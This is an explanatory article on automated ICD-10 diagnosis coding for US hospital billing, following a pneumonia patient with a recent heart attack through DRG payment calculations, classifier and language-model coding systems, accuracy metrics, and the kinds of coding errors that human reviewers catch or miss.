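# Automated diagnosis coding for hospital billing, and how human coders catch or miss its errors

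## How a hospital stay becomes diagnosis codes and a payment

Clinical coding means translating a patient's hospital record into standard codes. Diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization oversees, and each ICD code stands for one diagnosis. Researchers use the codes to track disease, and health officials use them to allocate resources. In many countries, the codes also determine what a hospital earns from a stay. Several companies now sell software that reads the record and proposes codes, mostly to help the human coders who assign them. How much the software helps depends on whether the coder notices when a proposed code is wrong.

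A US example is a 70-year-old woman on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, who spends four days in hospital with pneumonia. She had a heart attack a week before admission, and the ward team monitors her heart and adjusts her heart drugs throughout the stay.

### From the ward to a list of codes

Notes, laboratory results and X-ray reports collect in a patient's electronic record while she is on the ward. When she goes home, the attending doctor writes a discharge summary with the diagnoses and the treatment. The case then waits in a queue until a coder opens it. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical order of events in US hospitals.

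The coder works with ICD-10-CM, the US billing version of the classification. It has around 68,000 diagnosis codes, about five times as many as the previous version, according to *Automated Clinical Coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022). The first three characters of a code give the disease category and the rest narrow it down. J18 is pneumonia with no organism named, J18.1 is the lobar form, and J18.9 covers cases with no further detail.

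Britain's National Health Service (NHS) teaches coders to work in four steps. They analyse the doctor's wording to pick out the key term, locate it in the alphabetical index, assign the tentative code given there, and verify that code against the full list with its notes and exclusions. Much of the difficulty is in the first step. Dong and colleagues note that the discharge summary alone averages about 1,500 words in MIMIC-III, a US intensive-care dataset that researchers often use to test coding software. The text contains many abbreviations, and a question mark may be the only sign that the doctor was unsure. Other documents can be missing or contradict the summary.

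The coder then has to put the codes in order, which is called sequencing. The principal diagnosis goes first. This is the condition that, after investigation, turned out to be chiefly responsible for the admission, and it need not be the most serious one. The woman came in because of pneumonia, so J18.9 goes first even though a heart attack is arguably more dangerous. The secondary diagnoses follow. These are other conditions that the staff treated, monitored or investigated during the stay, or that prolonged it. Her heart attack is a secondary diagnosis because the team was still managing it.

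The code for a heart attack depends on how long ago it happened. The patient had a non-ST elevation infarction, a common type that doctors distinguish from other types by the heart tracing, coded I21.4. *I21.4 Non-ST elevation (NSTEMI) myocardial infarction*, from the coding-software vendor RapidClaims, reproduces the official code text, which limits the category to infarctions that are acute or no more than 28 days old. An old infarction is coded I25.2. Hers was one week old, so I21.4 applies.

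If the summary mentions only a "recent MI" (myocardial infarction, or heart attack) and gives no date, the coder may not guess when it happened. Instead, the coder sends the doctor a query, a written question about the record, and the doctor clarifies or amends the documentation. The query should set out the relevant findings without steering the doctor toward a diagnosis or mentioning how the answer would affect payment. The coder then codes from the reply. If the doctor still considers a diagnosis uncertain at discharge, then under the ICD-10 rules, coders report it for an inpatient but not for an outpatient, as *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

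### What the codes are worth

A program known as a grouper takes the finished list and sorts the stay into a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a payment class for stays of similar cost. Procedures matter too, but this patient had no operation and her diagnosis codes settle the class. The hospital puts the codes on a claim and sends it to Medicare. The Healthcare Financial Management Association, a US body for hospital finance staff, gives the formula in HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026):

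payment = base rate × relative weight

The base rate is the hospital's price for a case of average cost. Each DRG has a relative weight, which measures the average resources its cases use compared with the average across all DRGs. Cases in a DRG with a weight of 2 need, on average, about twice the usual resources.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, divides ordinary pneumonia into three DRGs in the current edition of its *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG Definitions Manual* (v44.0, 2026). A stay goes to DRG 193 if the claim has a secondary diagnosis from the agency's list of major complications or comorbidities (MCCs). It goes to DRG 194 if the claim has a secondary diagnosis from the list of lesser ones (CCs) but no MCC, and to DRG 195 if it has neither. HFMA reports that CMS's tests for dividing a group this way include that each level should have at least 500 cases and that average costs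 should differ between levels by at least 20% and at least $2,000.

I21.4, a heart attack code, counts as a major complication or comorbidity (MCC) when it is a secondary diagnosis. CMS specifies that certain principal diagnoses cancel the status of certain secondary ones, but pneumonia does not cancel the MCC status of I21.4. The latest annual revision did not change that status either. The severity changes in *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026), a fact sheet from AHIMA, the American coders' professional association, all concern codes for homelessness and poor housing.

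The calculations below use the weights for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, from Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital*, a state copy of the Medicare table. The Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* lists the national base rate for that year as $6,752.61.

| Secondary diagnoses on the claim | DRG | Relative weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
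| None that counts | 195 | 0.6285 | $4,244 |
| A CC | 194 | 0.8059 | $5,442 |
| An MCC, such as I21.4 | 193 | 1.3144 | $8,876 |

The heart attack code adds $4,632 and more than doubles the payment. If the heart attack had happened five weeks before admission, the code would be I25.2, which is on neither list, and the hospital would get $4,244 for what might be much the same care. A second MCC would add nothing to the payment because the stay is already in the top class. Listing the heart attack first would move the stay from the pneumonia classes to DRGs 280 to 282, which cover heart attack patients who leave hospital alive and had 2026 weights from 0.7231 to 1.6041.

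In practice, Medicare splits the base rate into a labor part and a non-labor part and multiplies the labor part by a local wage index. For fiscal 2027 the national rate rose to about $6,849, and by HFMA's figures a hospital in an area with a wage index of 1.2 would start from roughly $7,754. Medicare also pays separately for capital costs and adds supplements for teaching hospitals and exceptionally expensive cases. The codes still affect payment in the same way, because the weight multiplies whatever rate the hospital has.

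Over-coding is reporting a code that the record does not support, and under-coding is leaving out one that it does. In this example, over-coding would cost Medicare $4,632 and under-coding would cost the hospital the same amount, which is one reason payers audit claims. Coding also affects Medicare's total spending. When Medicare introduced the current severity levels in fiscal 2008, it expected hospitals to document and code more thoroughly even though their patients were no sicker, and it adjusted its rates to offset the extra spending. Later rate reductions to recover such spending totaled 3.9%. Medicare has since restored about three percentage points, and the remainder, just under one point, is now the subject of a federal lawsuit.

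### Who does the coding

In the US and the UK, trained specialists do the coding. In Scandinavian hospitals, junior doctors commonly do it and medical secretaries check the result, according to Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*. They suspect this arrangement partly explains some poor audit results. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare found 22% of main diagnoses wrong in hospital cancer care, and Norway's Auditor General found up to 40% wrong for lung diseases. The Norwegian audit covered selected records from 2017, so its figure is a poor guide to Norwegian coding in general.

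In Denmark, secretaries did the coding until 2016, when doctors took it over on top of their other duties, Edin and colleagues report. Danish hospitals have less to gain from a long list of diagnoses, because payment depends mainly on the primary diagnosis and the procedures. Some secondary diagnoses raise the payment, but only under certain conditions. The payment calculation excludes the chapter of codes for external causes, which includes suicide attempts.

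Emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had a median of fourteen ICD-10 codes each, compared with two in Danish emergency departments. Edin and colleagues attribute the difference to dedicated coding staff and to American hospitals being "reimbursed for all diagnoses". The quoted phrase is slightly inaccurate for Medicare inpatients, because one MCC raises the payment as much as five would. But coders who don't know in advance which secondary diagnosis will affect the payment have good reason to record them all. A Danish doctor entering codes at the end of a shift has very little reason to do so.

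### How long it takes, and how often people get it right

Dong and colleagues report that a coder in NHS Scotland codes about 60 cases a day, or one every seven to eight minutes. They add that a department of 25 to 30 coders handles more than 20,000 cases a month and usually still has a backlog, which can run to several months or more than a year. Edin and colleagues cite more than thirty minutes for an average US inpatient case. Longer records and longer code lists may explain much of the difference. Coders in the two countries weren't timed on the same cases, so the figures cannot show that one country's coders are faster.

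The coding accuracy figure that researchers quote most comes from Burns and colleagues' 2012 systematic review of thirty-two studies. Median accuracy for primary diagnoses (here, principal diagnoses) was 80.3%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 63.3% to 94.1%. Gan and colleagues cite another figure from the same review, a median of 83.2% for UK coding, with individual studies ranging from 50% to 98%.

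The studies behind this wide spread define "accuracy" differently. Some count a code as wrong only if the first three characters are wrong, while most check four, and many mistakes occur at the fourth. In Scotland's own assessment for 2019–2020, the same coders were 92.5% accurate for main conditions at three characters and 88.8% at four. They also left out around 20% of common conditions, omissions that neither percentage includes.

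Measuring a coder's accuracy also requires deciding what to count. Suppose the correct list for the woman with pneumonia has four codes: pneumonia, heart attack, uncomplicated diabetes and high blood pressure. A coder reports all of them except the heart attack.

- On the principal diagnosis alone, the coder scores 100%.
- On the Jaccard score, the number of codes that the two lists share divided by the number of different codes on either list, the result is 3/4, or 75%.
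- On exact match, which asks whether the whole list is right, the case is a failure.

Meanwhile, the stay has dropped from DRG 193 to DRG 195, which cuts the hospital's payment by more than half. No standard accuracy measure tracks payment closely, because most codes don't affect it and a few change it a lot.

Exact match is the strictest of the three measures, and people do not do especially well on it. Gan and colleagues cite a UK study of 50 hospital episodes in which coders got the entire list right 54% of the time, and a UK hospital that averaged 67.5% over four months. Anyone who compares software with "human accuracy" therefore has to say which figure they mean. A program that gets 70% of complete lists right looks inferior next to 80.3% but very good next to 54%.

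### Assisted and automatic coding

Manual coding is slow, creates backlogs and produces a fair number of mistakes, so hospitals have a clear reason to use software. In assisted coding, the software suggests codes and a coder decides on each one before billing. In automatic coding, the software assigns codes that go to billing without a coder checking them first.

People in the field use these terms inconsistently. AHIMA's definition of computer-assisted coding, which Chomutare and colleagues quote, is close to the first sense: software generates a set of codes for people to review and validate. Gan and colleagues use "assisted" more broadly, for any manual coding with software support, even if the software is only a search box for codes. The main feature of CodeAssist, a commercial 3M system that many hospitals use, is automatic coding, despite the product's name.

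Assisted coding is the usual plan. Easy-ICD, a Scandinavian research tool that Chomutare and colleagues built, shows five to seven codes for a piece of text, and the coder picks one, several or none. They considered full automation nearly impossible with the methods of 2025, and wanted a person to control the final codes in any case. This division of labor is appealing because software can search tens of thousands of codes in an instant, and the coder can bring knowledge of the rules and a sense of what the doctors meant.

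With automated coding, a coder who used to build the list of codes from the record instead edits a list produced by software, and the hospital relies on that edit to remove the software's errors. In 2022, Dong and colleagues raised the open question of how a system should present its output so that coders disregard the errors but still make the most of the correct codes. They also asked whether coders would trust such a system. Coders would have to trust it enough to use its correct codes while still checking for errors that would otherwise reach the bill.

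Suppose the woman's heart attack had happened seven weeks before admission and the software still proposed I21.4. That would be a wrong suggestion, a code the record does not support. It would look like any other suggestion on the screen, and a coder would reject it only after checking the date in the notes. Now suppose the heart attack was one week old, as it really was, and the software left it out. This is a missing suggestion. Nothing on the screen shows the omission, and the list of codes may look complete, so the coder has to find the heart attack in the record without prompting.

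## How software proposes codes and how its accuracy is measured

How the software builds its list partly determines whether the woman's heart attack appears on the coder's screen. There are two main designs. A trained classifier learns from thousands of stays that people have already coded, then scores every code it has learned. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, picks the conditions out of the notes and looks up codes for them, much as a coder would. Researchers judge both designs with the same few measures, and a system can score well on one and very poorly on another.

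### The trained classifier

Researchers still compare new systems with PLM-ICD, a classifier that Huang, Tsai and Chen introduced in *PLM-ICD* (2022). They trained it on 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and the codes that people at the hospital had assigned to each stay, called the reference codes. Training adjusts the classifier until its output comes close to these codes, and researchers then score it against the reference codes for stays it has not seen.

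The first obstacle is length, because the language model inside PLM-ICD accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and an average summary has about 2,000. PLM-ICD therefore cuts the text into segments of 128 tokens and drops everything after token 3,072. The language model processes each segment separately, turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. If "NSTEMI" is in one segment and "one week before admission" is in the next, neither phrase affects the other's vectors.

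The program then joins the vectors from all the segments and works out, for each code separately, how much each token should count. Researchers call this step attention. For I21.4, the recent heart attack, a well-trained model would put most of the weight on "NSTEMI" and almost none on the patient's diabetes tablets. The weights for one code add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the token vectors is a condensed version of the summary for that code alone:

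d = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the token vectors and a₁ to aₙ are the weights. The program takes the inner product of d and a vector c that it has learned for the code, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

confidence score = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·d))

When Huang and colleagues replaced attention with one general vector for the whole document, the model's F1 score (defined below) fell from 59.8% to 48.0%, the largest loss from any part they removed.

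Finally, a threshold decides which codes go on the list. Huang and colleagues tried thresholds on a separate set of stays and kept the one that performed best. This step does not compare the proposed codes with each other. If I21.4 and I25.2, the code for an old heart attack, both score above the threshold, both go on the list, even though the woman had only one heart attack.

This kind of classifier also cannot usefully propose a code that never occurred in its training data. Gan and colleagues calculated that the ICD-10 portion of MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the dataset, contains under 19% of the roughly 139,000 US diagnosis and procedure codes.

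### The language model with a code book

A language model can also write codes from memory. *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these codes do not exist, some are not supported by the note, and some are close in meaning to the right code but wrong. Newer systems therefore give the model access to the reference books.

Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, built such a system around the four steps that the NHS teaches its coders. The same language model runs at each step with different instructions. For the woman with pneumonia, it would go roughly like this:

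1. The model copies out passages that might justify a code, such as "NSTEMI one week prior to admission".
2. A search program finds the ten terms in the alphabetical index that are closest in meaning to each passage. The model selects the terms that fit, and these lead to candidate codes, perhaps both I21.4 and I25.2.
3. The model checks the candidates against the note and the relevant chapter of the coding guidelines. The 28-day limit should eliminate I25.2 here.
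4. The model merges the results and applies the notes in the code book about codes that exclude each other or must appear in a certain order.

Each step removes wrong codes, but it can remove right ones too. With the largest model that Motzfeldt and colleagues tried, the first step found 62% of the right codes, but only 6% of the codes it led to were right. After the fourth step, the list included 47% of the right codes, and 40% of the codes on it were right. If the first step misses the heart attack, there is no candidate code for the later steps to check.

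Chen and colleagues use a similar design but build in more of the code book's structure. Their system rewrites "CKD stage 3b" as "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b" and searches down the ICD hierarchy from broad categories to specific codes. It also attaches rules to the candidates, for example that the code for anemia in chronic kidney disease must come after the code for the kidney disease. The model then rates each candidate as supported, possible or not supported. The system keeps both the supported and the possible codes, so a coder using it would see some codes that the model had rated only as possible.

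These systems can in principle propose any of the 70,000 or so diagnosis codes, including ones that no training set contains. They are also easier to update when the rules change each year, because the hospital can replace the reference files, whereas a classifier needs new training examples.

### Scoring one list of codes

Suppose a classifier gives the woman's stay the scores below and gives every other code less than 0.1. The numbers are invented. The reference list has the same four codes: pneumonia, recent heart attack, diabetes and high blood pressure.

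| Code | Condition | Confidence score | On the reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| J18.9 | Pneumonia | 0.96 | Yes |
| I10 | High blood pressure | 0.91 | Yes |
| E11.9 | Diabetes without complications | 0.84 | Yes |
| I25.2 | Old heart attack | 0.62 | No |
| I50.9 | Heart failure | 0.55 | No |
| I21.4 | Recent heart attack | 0.38 | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software proposes the first five codes, and three of them are right.

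- **Precision** is the share of proposed codes that are right: 3/5, or 60%.
- **Recall** is the share of right codes that the software proposes: 3/4, or 75%.
- **The F1 score** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 67%. It is never higher than the ordinary average, and it is low if either precision or recall is low.
- **The Jaccard score**, shared codes divided by all the different codes on the two lists, is 3/6, or 50%.
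- **The exact match rate** is the share of completely correct lists, and this one fails.
- **Recall among the top k** ignores the threshold and looks at the k codes with the highest scores. It is 75% for the top five and 100% for the top six.

So the same list earns 67%, 50% or nothing, depending on the measure. The threshold matters as well:

| Threshold | Codes proposed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
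|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 67% | 100% | 80% | 67% |

A researcher who wanted the best F1 score would choose 0.7. The list at 0.7 has no wrong codes, but it leaves out the heart attack, which is worth $4,632 to the hospital. The list at 0.3 includes the heart attack, along with two wrong codes for the coder to reject, and has a lower F1 score.

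Gan and colleagues make this criticism of the field in general. Many studies fixed the threshold at 0.5 without giving a reason. A 2023 replication of six models, led by Joakim Edin, tuned the threshold, which was an improvement, but still used the same one for every code, as if all mistakes were equally serious. For assisted coding, Gan and colleagues recommend measuring recall among the top k suggestions, because a few wrong options do little harm if the right one is among them. This is reasonable as long as coders reject the wrong options.

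Results for many stays can be averaged in several ways. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common codes dominate. Macro-F1 averages the scores of individual codes, so a code that occurs five times counts as much as the one for high blood pressure. PLM-ICD's original scores on MIMIC-III were 59.8% micro and 10.4% macro, so it did very badly on most of the codes it could propose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, retrained PLM-ICD on a version of the data that excluded codes with fewer than ten training examples. Micro-F1 was almost unchanged at 59.7%, but macro-F1 was 28.3%. Much of the macro score evidently depends on which rare codes researchers include.

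### From single codes to whole stays

A bill carries the whole list, and errors add up quickly over a long one. Suppose that software, or a person for that matter, gets each code right 95% of the time. Assume also that a stay has 14.5 codes, close to the median of fourteen for emergency patients in Boston, and that errors are independent of each other. The chance that every code is right is then

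0.95^14.5 ≈ 0.48

so slightly more than half of all stays would contain at least one error. For 90% of stays to be fully right, accuracy per code would have to be about 99.3%. With only two codes, the median in Danish emergency departments, 95% per code would be enough.

Real errors are not independent. A confusing record probably produces several at once, which leaves more of the other stays with none. At 95% accuracy per code, a stay has about 0.7 errors on average. The share of fully correct stays could then range from about 27%, if no stay had more than one error, to 95%, if the errors fell in as few stays as possible. The 48% is therefore only a rough guide, and it doesn't account for unsupported codes that the software adds to an otherwise complete list.

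Actual systems fall far below 95%. Gan and colleagues report that none of the six models in the 2023 replication matched the full code set in more than 1.1% of stays on any of three versions of the MIMIC data. The UK coders mentioned earlier reached 54% and 67.5%. PLM-ICD's Jaccard score was between 42% and 47% for full codes and between 51% and 55% when only the first three characters had to be right.

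Gan and colleagues conclude that PLM-ICD is at best half as good as an average human coder. It is surely less accurate, but the ratio is rough because the human studies used other records and several definitions of accuracy, and the MIMIC patients are intensive-care and emergency cases with long lists of diagnoses. The reference codes can also include conditions that are not in the discharge summary, so no program could find them there.

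### What the usual tests leave out

Many published scores are much higher than these because the test was easier. Studies commonly test only the 50 most frequent codes. Gan and colleagues found that these make up 34% of all code occurrences in MIMIC-III, and that no stay had all its codes among them. Even the 800 most frequent codes fully covered only about 20% of stays. Of the 25 studies they tabulated, eight reported only top-50 results.

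Testing on only the 50 most common codes can also change which model looks best. In one early comparison, a plain neural network scored higher than a newer model with per-code attention on those 50 codes, but lower on the full set. A hospital that chose its software by the top-50 score could therefore pick the model that is less accurate across all codes.

The AUC-ROC can also make a model look better than it is. It measures how reliably the model ranks stays that have a code above stays that do not, and PLM-ICD scores over 95% on it. But suppose ten stays in 10,000 have a certain code, and the model ranks a typical one of them above 99% of the stays without it. The AUC-ROC is then about 99%, even though about 100 stays without the code rank above the one that has it. Gan and colleagues point out that PLM-ICD's mean average precision, a measure that does penalize such false alarms, is below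 70%.

Nearly all of these tests also ignore the order of the codes. A list with the woman's heart attack first and her pneumonia second would count as an exact match, even though that order would move the stay to a different family of payment groups.

### Language models since 2024

In 2024, Ali Soroush and colleagues published "Large language models are poor medical coders" in *NEJM AI*. People still repeat the title as a general verdict, but Wang and colleagues point out that such findings came mainly from models that were not trained for the task.

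Wang and colleagues tested how much training improves the coding of MIMIC-IV discharge summaries by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With prompting alone, the model's best micro-F1 was 3.0%. Fine-tuning, or further training on summaries paired with their reference codes, raised the score to 52.0%. The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several code lists for each summary and was trained to favor lists with above-average F1 scores. This raised its score to 58.6%, or 58.7% in a variant that focused on codes the model had previously missed. PLM-ICD scored 59.6% on the same data.

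The jump from 3.0% exaggerates the effect of training on medical knowledge because some of the untrained model's failures were invalid codes or answers in the wrong format. A small model also stores less knowledge than a large one.

Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of Llama 3 70B, a much larger open model, from 18% to 70% on diagnosis codes. But a language model had written the test notes around codes chosen beforehand, using the same process that produced the training notes. Real records are messier, so the 70% isn't comparable to scores on MIMIC. Cook and colleagues also mention near-perfect results for language models with lookup tools, but those come from tests with a single diagnostic term, where the model doesn't have to find the diagnoses in a long record.

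Scores are lower for systems that look codes up in real notes. Motzfeldt and colleagues tested theirs on MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III records in which people had linked each code to the words that justify it. When choosing from about 1,000 codes, their largest model had a micro-F1 of 43%, against 48% for PLM-ICD, but a higher macro-F1, 28% against 25%. PLM-ICD had an advantage because its training data came from the same hospital as the test records. A medium-sized model dropped from 38% to 32% when it had to choose from all 70,000 codes.

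*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at rare codes. The researchers used 150 MIMIC-IV summaries, 50 for each level of rarity, to compare PLM-ICD with two systems built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One system followed the fixed steps of Motzfeldt and colleagues, and the other could use nine search and lookup tools in any order. They also tested Opus 4.6 without tools. The table gives the micro-F1 scores.

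| System | Rare codes (up to 100 training examples) | Uncommon codes (101 to 1,000) | Common codes (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 22.7% | 47.1% | 65.6% |
| Opus 4.6, fixed steps | 56.0% | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| Opus 4.6, free use of tools | 35.4% | 42.5% | 57.7% |
| Opus 4.6, no tools | 18.2% | 28.5% | 49.8% |

The classifier is still the best on common codes, and the fixed steps do far better than the other methods on rare ones. The bottom row also shows how much the 2024 conclusion depended on the model. Opus 4.6 scores almost 50% on common codes from memory, though it still does poorly on rare ones.

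However, the fixed steps failed almost completely on codes for injuries and their external causes. A patient who breaks a wrist falling off a ladder at home needs a code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place. On 153 summaries with such codes, the fixed steps scored 1% to 3% on those codes, while the system with free use of tools scored 28% to 36% and PLM-ICD scored 26% to 44%. Yock and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed search, which did not bring up the accompanying codes for cause and place. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be chance.

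Better searching would not fix every error. When Opus 4.6 had free use of the tools, it found about 67,000 candidate codes over the whole test and submitted 2.8% of them, but only 56% of the submitted codes were right. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in place of Opus 4.6, the fixed steps did considerably worse, at 34.1% on rare codes and 43.6% on common ones. Both companies have since released newer models, and Yock and colleagues acknowledge that newer releases may change the results.

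Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *LearnActCoder*, used one instance of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, to propose codes and a second to review them. On 250 MIMIC-IV notes, precision averaged 36.1% and recall 48.0%. When the researchers added written lessons drawn from the system's mistakes on 25 other notes, precision rose to 40.3%, recall fell to 44.8%, and F1 barely changed, at 40.8%. In assisted coding, the lessons would leave the coder with fewer wrong suggestions to reject but more missing codes to find. These scores are averages over notes, so they are not directly comparable with the micro-F1 scores above.

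Language models have made little visible progress in coding whole hospital stays. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,000 MIMIC-IV cases and gave it the official guidelines, index and code list. The best of four set-ups, which ranged from a single search to a full agent system, got the complete set of codes right in 1% of cases, even though the order of the codes did not count. Motzfeldt and colleagues had found about 2% on MDACE, both for their own system and for PLM-ICD.

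Almost all of these scores on real notes come from research systems and from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Figures for commercial software are harder to find. Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, in *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, compared a commercial product, Solventum 360, with the human coders at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. Over 18,515 stays in 2025, the software's codes led to the same payment group (DRG) as the coders' codes in 10,312, or 56%. That is much better than 1%, but the test is much easier, because two quite different lists of codes can lead to the same DRG. It also measures agreement with the coders, so finding a diagnosis that a coder overlooked can count against the software.

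## Which errors the software makes, and which disagreements are not errors

An F1 score does not distinguish between kinds of mismatch with the reference codes, but some mistakes are much harder for a coder to catch than others. Anyone with a code book can spot a code that does not exist, but I25.2, the code for an old heart attack, looks normal until the coder reads in the notes that the heart attack happened last week. Some mismatches are not the software's mistakes, because the reference codes are wrong or because two competent coders would code the same stay differently.

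The table sorts common errors by what a coder can see without opening the record.

| Error | Example | Visible in the list of codes? |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not exist | A mistyped code that matches nothing in the code book | Yes |
| Order breaks a code-book rule | Dementia before the Alzheimer's disease that causes it | Yes |
| Required companion code missing | A fracture with no code for the fall | Yes, if the coder knows the rule |
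| Code too general | Diabetes of unspecified type | Partly, because "unspecified" is a hint |
| Wrong time or status | Last week's heart attack coded as an old one | No |
| Negation missed | A lung clot coded after a clear scan | No |
| Diagnosis inferred from a drug | Type 2 diabetes coded because the patient takes metformin | No |
| Diagnosis never proposed | A rare disease that the notes mention once | No |

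### Errors a coder can see in the list

Language models sometimes write codes that do not exist. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* lists these among the most frequent errors, along with typing mistakes such as transposed digits. Nonexistent codes are also the easiest errors to prevent, since software can look up each code before showing it. Ghaffari and colleagues, whose system does this, report that 99.86% of the ICD-10 codes it proposed for MIMIC-IV existed, but only about four in ten were correct.

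Some rules about order are just as easy to check. Where the code book pairs a disease with a condition it causes, the current US rules, CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), require the disease to come first, and notes such as "code first" mark these pairs. Motzfeldt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, which goes before dementia. The choice of principal diagnosis is harder to check. A coder can't tell from the codes J18.9 and I21.4 which belongs first, and can learn only from the clinical notes that the pneumonia brought the woman to hospital.

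Another error is coding a symptom alongside the disease that explains it. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) tested language models, mostly from 2024, on outpatient notes that experts had coded. The models often made this mistake, for example by coding difficulty walking alongside a displaced spinal disc. A coder who sees both codes has reason to suspect the error, but still has to confirm that the disc caused the difficulty.

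### Errors that show only in the record

Software can propose I25.2, the code for an old heart attack, for the woman with pneumonia simply because her notes contain the words "heart attack". Remer describes this error in *New techniques to improve computer-assisted coding accuracy*, where the software suggests the code even though the doctor wrote that the heart attack was "last week". I25.2 looks normal for a 70-year-old, so the coder has to find the date and remember the 28-day limit to reject it. If I21.4, the correct code and the one that raises the payment, is missing from the list, the coder also has to add it.

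Remer, a physician and consultant, was writing an opinion piece, so her examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Several concern whether a condition is current, past, suspected or ruled out. Software may suggest a code for current depression when a note mentions only a "history of depression". In one case, a patient with chronic kidney disease needed emergency dialysis after a sudden further loss of kidney function. The software suggested end-stage kidney disease and left out both the chronic disease and the sudden loss of function. The wrong code is believable because most people on long-term dialysis have end-stage disease.

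Suspected diagnoses are even harder, because coders report them for inpatients but not for outpatients. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested often coded suspected conditions for outpatients anyway. Edin and colleagues' Danish model had no information about the type of admission, so it could not have applied the rule.

Software can also miss a negation and code a condition that the note rules out. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) gives an invented example in which a classifier reads "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan" and assigns the code for an embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Doctors order that scan when an embolism is plausible, so the code will probably look plausible to the coder too. But that one sentence is enough to show that the code is wrong, and a coder who finds it can delete the code at once.

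A diagnosis inferred from a drug takes more work to reject. The Danish model sometimes proposed type 2 diabetes because the patient was taking metformin, a common diabetes drug. The patient may well have diabetes, but coders may not infer a diagnosis that nobody has written down, as Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) point out in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*. To reject the code as unsupported, the coder therefore has to check the whole record and confirm that the diagnosis is missing. Test results can cause the same problem. In one of Yuan and colleagues' cases, a model mistook an ordinary hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a blood test for diabetes, and coded diabetes.

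When a code is too general, the word "unspecified" at least gives the coder a reason to check it, because US rules allow such a code only when the record lacks the detail for a more specific one. Human coders overlook such details too. Edin and colleagues examined 50 records that hospital staff had coded as unspecified diabetes and the model had coded as type 1 or type 2. In 37 of them, doctors had recorded the type, typically just once, deep in a long text that repeated the plain word "diabetes" many times.

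There is no such hint when the software chooses a specific code that is slightly wrong. One of Yuan and colleagues' models coded pain in the right knee for a patient whose left knee hurt. The best model in their test with a simple prompt, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 43.0% when the whole code had to match. The score rose to 53.8% when a match up to two levels higher in the ICD hierarchy also counted, so a fair share of its errors were near misses. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency* reports that some models made more near misses after fine-tuning, because they attempted more specific codes instead of defaulting to broad ones.

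Software that checks its own codes against the code book will not catch most of these errors. In Yock and colleagues' tests on injury cases, the language model had looked up 74% to 95% of the wrong codes before submitting them. The code book defines I25.2, but the software needs the date of the heart attack from the patient's notes to tell whether the code applies.

### Codes the software never proposes

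Edin and colleagues' model never proposed 20.1% of the codes it could have used, mostly ones with few examples in the training data. Yock and colleagues' systems used language models with search tools. Of the injury and external-cause codes these systems missed, 66% to 86%, depending on the type of code, never came up in any search. Codes for the place of an accident were a particular problem. Coders add them because the guidelines call for them, and the note may not contain a phrase that would lead a search program to them.

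All six classifiers tested on 19,827 MIMIC-IV stays missed more codes than they wrongly added (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026, *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*). PLM-ICD, the most accurate, missed about 138,000 codes and wrongly added about 103,000, or roughly seven missing and five wrong codes per stay.

The language models in Yuan and colleagues' test tended to propose too many codes instead. The researchers consider this the lesser fault, because coders can remove extra codes more easily than they can spot omissions. That is plausible for a code that is obviously out of place but less so for I25.2, and the researchers did not test the claim.

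### How reliable the reference codes are

All of these counts depend on the reference codes being right, which there has long been reason to doubt. *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* describes an experiment with 100 records from French intensive-care units, collected between 1998 and 2004. Two senior physicians trained in the national guidelines recoded each record. Both agreed with the original primary diagnosis in 34% of cases, only one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. These were doctors rather than professional coders, and the records are old, but the people who chose the original codes had treated the patients.

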